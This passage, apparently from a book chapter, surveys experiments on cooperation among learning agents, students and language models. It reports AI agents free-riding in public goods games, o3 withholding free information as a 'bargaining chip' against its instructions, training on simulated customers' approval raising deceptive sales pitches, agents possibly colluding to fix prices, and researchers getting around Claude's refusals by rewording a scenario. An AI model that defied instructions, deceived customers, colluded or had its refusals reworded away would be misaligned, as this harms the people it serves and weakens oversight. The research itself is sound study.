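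| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 6 | 0 → 5 |
| Agent defects | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 |

The agent maximizes the combined reward by always cooperating, like any player whose w is above two-thirds. A selfish partner can therefore exploit it. Training won't correct this, because the agent gets a reward of 5 when its partner exploits it and only 2 if it retaliates.

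A smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. With w = 0.5, the agent gets more reward by defecting against a cooperator (5 rather than 4.5) and by cooperating with a defector (2.5 rather than 1.5). In a one-round game, it would therefore exploit cooperators and give in to defectors.

Duque and colleagues saw such exploitation in a negotiation game. Two agents divided items that they valued differently, and both did best if each took what it valued most. Selfish learners demanded as much as possible of every item and did badly against each other. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate when selfish learners exploited them. Advantage-alignment agents cooperated with each other and did not give in to an opponent that always demanded the maximum.

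Concern for others works better when a selfish partner also gains by cooperating with a cooperator. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 points each, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 points if the other player hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. A selfish player should hunt stag only if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If the player also values each of its partner's points at a quarter of its own (w = 0.25), the threshold falls to 20%, and with w above 0.5 the player should always hunt stag. A selfish partner can then learn to hunt stag too, because that earns it 4 points and hunting hare earns 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making just one agent care about its partners' rewards made good outcomes more likely for the group, and could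 raise that agent's own earnings in the long run.

This route comes closer to kindness than shaping does, because the concern doesn't depend on what the partner can do in return. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes building this concern into language models. Hewson defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another's reward, and suggests training a model on the reward its conversation partner would have received. The model would estimate this by swapping the names in the conversation and imagining itself in the other's place. Hewson reports no experiments, and he acknowledges that the method assumes other people want what the model wants. The method also considers only the person in the conversation, so it would give the model no reason to refuse if that person asked it to harm someone else.

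## Does more intelligence bring more cooperation? Students and language models

In Leibo and colleagues' video games, agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other. Researchers can't enlarge a person's brain as they can a network, but they can group people by intelligence test score and have each group play the same game. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, did this with British university students, almost none of whom had studied game theory.

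### Students grouped by test score

The students first took an intelligence test. Two days later, the higher scorers came to one session and the lower scorers to another. The researchers didn't tell them how they had chosen the groups, and when they asked roughly 100 of the students afterwards, only one or two guessed correctly.

In the main experiment, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. When a game ended, the students switched partners and started a new one, continuing for 45 minutes. A student who broke off mutual cooperation gained 2 points in that round. But if the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the student earned 23 fewer points in each later round, an expected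 loss of 69 points over an average of three more rounds.

The two groups cooperated at similar rates in their first five games. After that, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to lower scorers' greater tendency to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, a mistake that lost them more than it gained. Psychologists call this goal neglect, which means failing to apply a rule that one knows and could state. Higher scorers punished defection at least as quickly as lower scorers did.

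Intelligence made much less difference to cooperation when players didn't have to give up an immediate gain for a larger future one. In a repeated stag hunt, a player who abandoned the joint hunt immediately earned 25 points instead of 48, and both groups soon learned to hunt together. In another game, players did best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome. Higher scorers learned to alternate sooner, but pairs in both groups kept alternating once they had started.

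When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low among higher and lower scorers alike, apart from one unusual session. Suppose a student chooses between tit for tat and always defecting, and expects every partner to play one or the other. With a 75% chance of another round, tit for tat earns more if at least 16% of partners play it too. With a 50% chance, at least 38% must play it. Cooperation could still earn more in the shorter games, but it was riskier.

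The higher scorers didn't seem kinder, either. The two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Proto and colleagues also grouped other students by agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, which includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable students cooperated about ten percentage points more in the first round, but most of this difference later disappeared, whereas intelligence affected how much students cooperated by the end.

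When higher and lower scorers played together, cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged, which suggests that the higher scorers were not exploiting the others. Lower scorers did better in mixed sessions than among themselves. But these players did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that disclosing the scores reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, disclosure could also lead higher scorers to try to force the outcome they preferred. Intelligence can therefore help a group cooperate but also give its more intelligent members a reason to treat the others worse.

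### Language models that reason before they answer

Thinking longer might have a different effect from being more intelligent. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took longer, though other researchers dispute what this means. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) looked for a similar pattern by comparing ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

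The models played three games, 100 times each. In the dictator game, a model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who had none and could not respond. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could keep 100 points or give them up so that its partner received 200. In a public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them in a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Each contribution therefore gave every player 50 points, including the contributor. The table shows each maker's results without and with reasoning.

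| Models | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

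Every reasoning version gave less, but the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated nearly every time when it reasoned, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. You could predict a model's choice at least as well from who made it as from whether it reasoned.

The dictator game comes closest to testing kindness, because the partner can do nothing in return. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in that game, but it nearly always refused to give in the prisoner's dilemma, where each point it gave up was worth two to its partner. This doesn't look like steady concern for the partner's welfare. A preference for equal shares might explain the difference, since the partner in the dictator game started with nothing. Familiarity might also explain it, because the dictator game is well known and an even split is the obvious fair answer.

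Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose. The share of trials in which it contributed to the public good fell from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. In one trial, the last of the five steps it wrote was to consider the uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt had not told GPT-4o to serve itself. That aim came from its own reasoning about how to play, so the added reasoning may have changed the model's goal as well as how well it pursued it.

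The researchers then had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or a mix of both, play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups containing only GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups containing only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds. But o1 contributed more in mixed groups than in groups of only o1, so its contributions depended partly on who else was in the group. The researchers did not tell the models that the game would be repeated, partly to keep them from recalling published advice about repeated games. The models therefore could not plan for later rounds, which is how intelligence had helped the students.

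### Free-riding when players can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, based on a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

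In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to reward another member by adding one token to their score, or to punish them by taking away three. Enforcement is itself a social dilemma, because everyone gains when free-riders start to contribute but only the punisher pays.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices that were 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | close to 0% by the end |
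| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning* | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

*One run only; the other models had five.

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Contributions by o1-mini declined to zero, and its responses often justified this on the grounds that free-riding would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning always produces more free-riding. The high setting had only one run, so the rise may be due to chance. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so comparing them with the ordinary models cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that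 of other features of OpenAI's training.

People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse, so free-riders among the models risked less punishment. The experimenters also gave the agents new labels every round, so no agent could reward or punish a particular player for what it did in earlier rounds. The prompts did not state a goal, but they named the game, asked for "the best strategy" and showed each agent its total score, and the sample history also gave its rank. A model could reasonably interpret this as a request to win. When the researchers tried a prompt written as a story and varied the rules, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so the wording was probably not the whole explanation.

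These two studies show that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but they are poor evidence of how today's models would behave, because the developers of all the models tested have since released newer ones.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In the games so far, a selfish player had a reason not to give. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder could send it for free and keep its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

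Agents that asked for everything they needed and sent everything they were asked for could complete about 204 tasks. Models might complete fewer because they did not help, or because they failed to ask for information or submit finished work. To separate these causes, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one setup, software made all the requests and the agents had to send the information. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks.

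| Model | Ordinary game | Software asks, model helps | Model asks, software helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at requesting it. OpenAI's o3 was good at requesting information but often failed to share it. It completed 95% of the tasks when software supplied the information and only 15% when it had to supply the information itself. The notes it wrote before acting suggest that much of this was deliberate. About 39% of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Nothing in the game was for sale, but o3 described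 one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", and GPT-5-mini proposed swaps. A model's notes may not reveal what caused its choice, but here they match what it did.

The evidence that o3-mini withholds help is weaker. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and its output collapsed only when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, so some of the shortfalls in that column may not be refusals to help.

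A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure raised output by 83%. If o3 had been maximising the group's revenue, as instructed, it would not have needed the bonus. Its partners were copies of itself, and if they also withheld information, its bargaining might have made some sense.

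The results don't establish the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between a model's general capability and its performance was 0.16, which is close to zero. The eight models tested, all of which now have successors, are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

### Changing the maker, the units or the wording

Results from more recent models are also mixed. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. They told each agent to minimise its own total penalty. They multiplied all the penalties by a number that varied across the games from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from pounds to pence, so an agent that only tries to minimise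 its penalty should play the same way whatever the number.

The models' cooperation changed substantially with the units, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. Differences between models accounted for much of the variation. Each agent also received a line describing it as cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when this line described them as selfish. The Chinese and Arabic prompts were confusingly worded in terms of maximising a reward, which may explain some of the differences between languages, but the units also affected cooperation within each language.

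In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested four of the same models, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of GPT-5.4 Nano. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. If every player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing therefore leaves the group better off only when p is above one-half.

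Four of the models paid about 20 units each whether the risk was 10% or 90%, and Grok 4.20 usually paid far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero. Those payments protected nobody, so they weren't effective kindness. Removing moral language from the prompt hardly changed this, but telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered did, as the next table shows.

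| Model | Paid at zero risk, original prompt | Paid at zero risk, told to care only about own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Several models could also identify which choice had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, yet kept paying the same amount. The students who defected after mutual cooperation may likewise have failed to act on a rule they knew.

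Neither study compared weaker and stronger models from the same maker, so they can't show that provider or framing always matters more than capability. But they show that a single model's cooperation can change a great deal while its ability stays the same. Most of the models they used are small, cheap versions that companies might run in large numbers, and xAI has since replaced Grok 4.20.

### Skill at a goal is not a disposition

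The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the players had different goals and different prospects of playing together again. Some players may also have recognised the game.

| Experiment | Could players plan for later rounds? | What were they trying to maximise? | Might they have known the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto and colleagues | Yes, with a 50% or 75% chance of each | Points worth money to them | Unlikely, as most had not studied game theory |
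| Li and Shirado | No | Not stated | Yes, the games are standard |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes, but players' labels changed every round | Not stated, though asked for the best strategy | Yes, the prompt named it |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes | The group's revenue | Unlikely, as it was built for the study |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, for ten rounds | Their own score, by minimising penalties | Yes, it used the familiar story of two prisoners |
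| Huynh and colleagues | Yes, for ten rounds | Not stated, or their own payoff | Yes, though one version did not name it |

The same skill at earning points could have led the students to cooperate, because their partners would remember what they had done, and the reasoning models to defect, because they had been given no future interactions to consider.

Recall could push a model towards defection or cooperation. Textbooks explain that defection dominates in a single round, while popular accounts of Axelrod's tournaments praise tit for tat. Recall might explain some of the models' choices, but it doesn't explain the effect of changing the units in Han and colleagues' experiment. A model that had recognised the prisoner's dilemma and applied its theory consistently would not have changed its choices when the units changed.

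A model told to maximise its own points may defect only because it is following instructions. The experiment measures how well it pursues that goal, and gives little evidence of what it would do without the instruction. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's helpfulness in Yadav and colleagues' game is weak evidence of kindness, because it was told to help the group. The bargaining by o3 is more revealing, since it went against the instructions and gained the group nothing.

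Leaving the goal out doesn't solve the problem, because the model then has to infer what the experimenter wants. That inference may reflect a tendency from training, but a disposition should persist when the wording changes. At zero risk, adding one statement about its goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payments from half its savings to almost nothing. Grok 4.20 kept paying, which looks more like a lasting tendency. But at other risk levels, rewording the prompt cut its payments from about 35 units to 21.

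A better test of kindness would give a model a goal other than helping, then let it help someone who could not repay it or affect that goal. The test would vary the wording, the units and how much the model gives up by helping. It would also have to check that the help benefited the recipient, since the payments at zero risk did not.

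## Selection among language-model agents

A model's disposition matters more if the model has many copies. When one model earns its users more money than another, people switch to it, rivals imitate it, and its developer has a reason to make the next version similar. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that this competition will favour AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. If so, a developer might make a kind model and still see it disappear from the market.

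### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies give their systems different goals and limits, firms with weaker designs copy better ones, and designs that earn more get used more. Software can also change much faster than animals do, so Hendrycks thinks millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

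The second premise is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks accepts that it sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development isn't such a case. He imagines companies that tell their AI never to break the law and less responsible ones that tell theirs not to get caught. An AI with the weaker rule can do everything the other can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Suppose both could make £100,000 illegally, with a one-in-ten risk of a fine. The law-abiding AI always declines, while the other goes ahead only if the fine is below £1 million, so on average the less scrupulous AI never earns less than the law-abiding one.

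Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He argues that even if some developers built altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that would outcompete them.

People can select for good conduct when they choose which AI systems to copy, as Belyaev's team did with foxes, but Hendrycks expects competition to limit this. He finds it highly improbable that one trustworthy laboratory will supply the whole world with AI that serves human wellbeing. Instead, he expects many developers, all under pressure to choose whatever works best. He predicts that companies will hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper, and will stop checking its work after months without a mistake. Companies that refuse will lose to those that don't, much like Schmookler's peaceful tribes. Eventually AI systems may design their own successors, leaving people with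 less say in what gets copied.

The fox evidence supports both sides, because Belyaev selected for tameness but the fur farmers who bred the foxes before him had selected mainly for coats. People select for traits that serve their goals, and a company in a competitive market has limited freedom to put kindness first.

A weakness of the two-rules example is that it assumes nobody treats the two AIs differently. If customers can tell which AI would cheat them, they may refuse to deal with it, just as Ann would refuse to lend to a Ben without a conscience. A court can also make the fine large enough or likely enough to remove the advantage. So the second premise depends on what others can see and punish, and researchers have begun to test this with language models.

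### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in a Moran process

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote some strategies with an aggressive attitude, some with a cooperative one and some with a neutral one, 25 of each for every style of prompt. A model then turned the descriptions into computer code. The researchers wanted to know which attitude would spread if successful agents were copied, so they used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

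1. Every agent plays a 1,000-round match against every other agent. For each match it draws a strategy at random from those written for its attitude.
2. The process picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice as many points is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random, whatever that agent's score.
4. The steps repeat until every agent has the same attitude.

The replicator dynamics describe a population so large that luck averages out. In a population of twelve, the less successful attitude sometimes takes over by luck. If all three attitudes earned the same, each agent would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the final population, so a population that started with eight aggressive agents would become entirely aggressive in 67% of runs. A figure above 67% means that selection favoured aggression, and a figure below it means that selection opposed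 it.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study used three styles of prompt with each model and ran each of the twelve combinations 500 times in every condition. In the conditions with mistakes, every move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The averages below are calculated from the twelve results in each condition.

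| Starting population | Mistakes? | Aggressive share at the start | Runs that ended all aggressive, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | No | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | Yes | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | No | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | Yes | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

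With equal starts and no mistakes, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutrality in the other two. The 2025 models had given similar results, with aggression taking over in 4% to 19% of runs.

Aggression did badly partly because aggressive agents harmed each other more than they harmed anyone else. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned about 1 point per round against each other and 1.9 against cooperative ones. Cooperative strategies also earned 1.9 against aggressive ones, but 3 with each other. Even when eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, an aggressive agent averages only 1.3 points per round and a cooperative one 2.2. Those eight make up 67% of the population but get only about 55% of the copies, assuming neutral agents do as well as cooperative ones.

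The cooperative agents could compete with aggressive ones because most of them did not cooperate unconditionally. Willis and colleagues found that both cooperative and neutral strategies tended to open with cooperation and then play roughly like tit for tat. A mistake can therefore lead two such players into a long cycle of retaliation. In the worst condition for cooperation, with mistakes and an aggressive majority, the aggressive agents' average share was 65%, almost exactly what they started with. Cooperation had lost nearly all its advantage, but aggression had gained little. Aggressive agents exceeded their starting share in only three combinations, all of them using Google's models.

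Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies seemed to help the aggressive ones prevail. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had an aggressive majority and no mistakes, 12% ended aggressive with the original strategies and 59% with the rewritten ones. But rewriting also made the aggressive strategies much more cooperative. Two of them earned 2.4 points per round against each other, up from 1, so the populations that ended aggressive after rewriting were far less hostile than the label suggests.

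The prompts assigned these attitudes to the models. The experiments show which instructions would spread if users copied successful neighbours, and how well each model can carry them out. They give much weaker evidence of how a model would behave without an assigned attitude. Under the simplest prompt, the neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of rounds. This hints that the models tend to cooperate without being told to, but it may only mean that they knew how to do well in a repeated game.

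Developers can make some instructions harder to carry out. When Willis and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an aggressive strategy in a scenario where academic researchers could share or hide their findings, it frequently refused. They got around the refusals by changing the academics to commercial engineers. The refusals were a small case of selection for good conduct, but users who wanted an aggressive agent could still get one by changing the scenario slightly.

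In the first experiment with newer models, each company's model turned its own descriptions into code, so a difference in coding skill could be mistaken for a difference in attitude. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by using one model to write all the code for strategies from four Chinese laboratories. From equal starts, with the simplest prompt and no mistakes, aggression took over in 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs, so the advantage of cooperation in these small populations is not limited to American models.

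### From pairs to crowds

A player in a two-person game can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but in a larger group, a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects selection. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under instructions to act either collectively or selfishly. Each simulated user then had one model and one attitude. Users compared their results with those of another user chosen at random, and were more likely to copy that user's model and attitude the more that user had earned.

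The strategies played three games. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 point, which is doubled and shared among the whole group. In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 points, but only if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows more slowly if they take too much. The table shows welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale where 100% is the best possible outcome.

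| Game | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups favor cooperation partly because a contributor gets back half a point for each point she gives up in a public goods group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of consisting entirely of such users, and these groups earn a lot. A group of 64 has practically no chance of this. Small groups therefore bring some cooperators together by chance, and Willis and colleagues think this kind of group selection kept cooperation going in two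 of the three games.

This experiment is a fairly direct test of the objection to Hendrycks. Users chose what was copied, but each chose whatever had earned individuals more, and in large groups nearly all of them ended up worse off. Nobody in the simulation could choose on behalf of the group. Selecting for good conduct probably requires someone who can, such as a regulator or a developer whose decision covers many users. The model also leaves out habit, loyalty and any preference users might have for an honest assistant.

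The first version of the study, from February 2026, also reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users put their own gain first. In the shared-resource game, three recent models did almost as badly as possible unless most users asked for collective strategies, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. But Mistral wrote much the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt requested, so it may have done less damage because it was bad at following the instruction to exploit others. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did well in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation. The revised version compares only current models, so it doesn't settle whether newer ones are worse.

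Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied indirect reciprocity, a different way to sustain cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. Their agents played the donor game, where one player can give something up so that another receives more. The recipient may never get the chance to repay, but giving can still be worthwhile if others later help the giver. Over repeated rounds of selection, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

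That order did not hold in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment with newer models, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, although the game was different. Each of Vallinder and Hughes's populations contained copies of only one model, which makes it easier for cooperators to meet other cooperators. People are likely to use many different models, so a generous model would have to deal with less generous ones.

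### Mediators and contracts

Companies and governments could also change the rules under which agents interact. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this, using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who undercuts the other gains. They told every model to maximise its own points.

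When the models played these games once with no further rules, all but GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models without reasoning defected as consistently as the reasoning models, whereas in earlier studies the free-riders were the reasoning models.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same two players kept meeting and could see each other's recent moves. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved before. The other two mechanisms were mediators and contracts. Each player designed and proposed one, and the players voted on which to use.

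A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It publishes its rule in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, the row player earns these points:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 3 | 0 |
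| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting and sometimes earns more, so even a selfish player has reason to delegate. This mediator works much like the programs that read each other's code. Like PrudentBot, it exploits harmless players, taking 5 points from anyone who cooperates without delegating.

A contract changes the payoffs by making players give each other points. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. The defector then keeps 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns at most 2. A court that fined the defector 3 points would also leave the defector with 2, but mutual defection would remain an equilibrium because a player who cooperated against a defector would still get nothing. Giving the points to the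 victim removes that equilibrium, as long as both players have signed and somebody enforces the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They first averaged them over every combination of models. Then they used the replicator dynamics to find what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

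| Mechanism | Average welfare at first | Average welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, also showing the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection lowered the average score without a mechanism and raised it with one. Users copied whatever earned more in both cases, but the mechanism changed which behavior earned more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated more than the other five models, which exploited it, and it had the lowest score. After selection removed it, the average fell because the remaining models had lost the partner they were exploiting. With a mediator, GPT-4o again had the lowest score, this time because it often failed to delegate. Selection removed it again, and the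 average rose because the remaining models delegated reliably.

The same thing happens in a simple population. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, even a 90% majority of cooperators shrinks to almost nothing. But under the contract just described, cooperators earn 3 points from everyone they meet, while defectors earn between 1 and 2. If cooperators start as only 10% of the population, their share rises to 23% after one generation, then to 42%, 61% and 74% over the next three.

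This is a strong reply to the claim that selection must favour selfish conduct, but it has limits. The test selected only among six existing models, so it can't show whether a new model would find a way round the rules. Under all the mechanisms, it also remained an equilibrium for every agent to defect and reject every proposal. And someone has to make the rules binding. Hendrycks himself proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, careful design of an AI's motives, and limits on what it may do.

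Contracts did not always lead to a fair split of the gains. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that went on to defect.

Reputation, the mechanism that matters most for kindness, worked worst. A partner who cannot repay or retaliate cannot offer a contract or punish anyone, so a selfish agent has a reason to treat her well only if others are watching and will treat the agent better as a result. The models did not reward cooperation in this way. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and giving them longer histories made matters worse. They may have struggled to interpret the records, since a player who defected might have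 been exploiting someone or punishing an exploiter.

The models were instructed to maximise their own points, and when they cooperated, they usually explained it as the best way to do that. Cooperation for this reason need not extend to anyone outside the agreement, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents for rival firms fixing prices together.

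### Training models to win approval

All these experiments selected among finished models or strategies. Developers can also use success in a market to train the model itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty. The title alludes to "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two competing pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a different character, commented on the pitches and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers instructed the models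 to stay truthful, and used another language model to check pitches written before and after training for false claims.

El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The sales figure means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie. The version of the training that produced this gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% figure means that the share of Llama's pitches containing a misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description didn't mention the material.

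The other two tasks followed the same method. In one, models wrote campaign statements for real candidates, and simulated voters chose between the statements. In the other, models wrote social media posts about real news stories for simulated users.

| Task and model* | Gain in head-to-head choices | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
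| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
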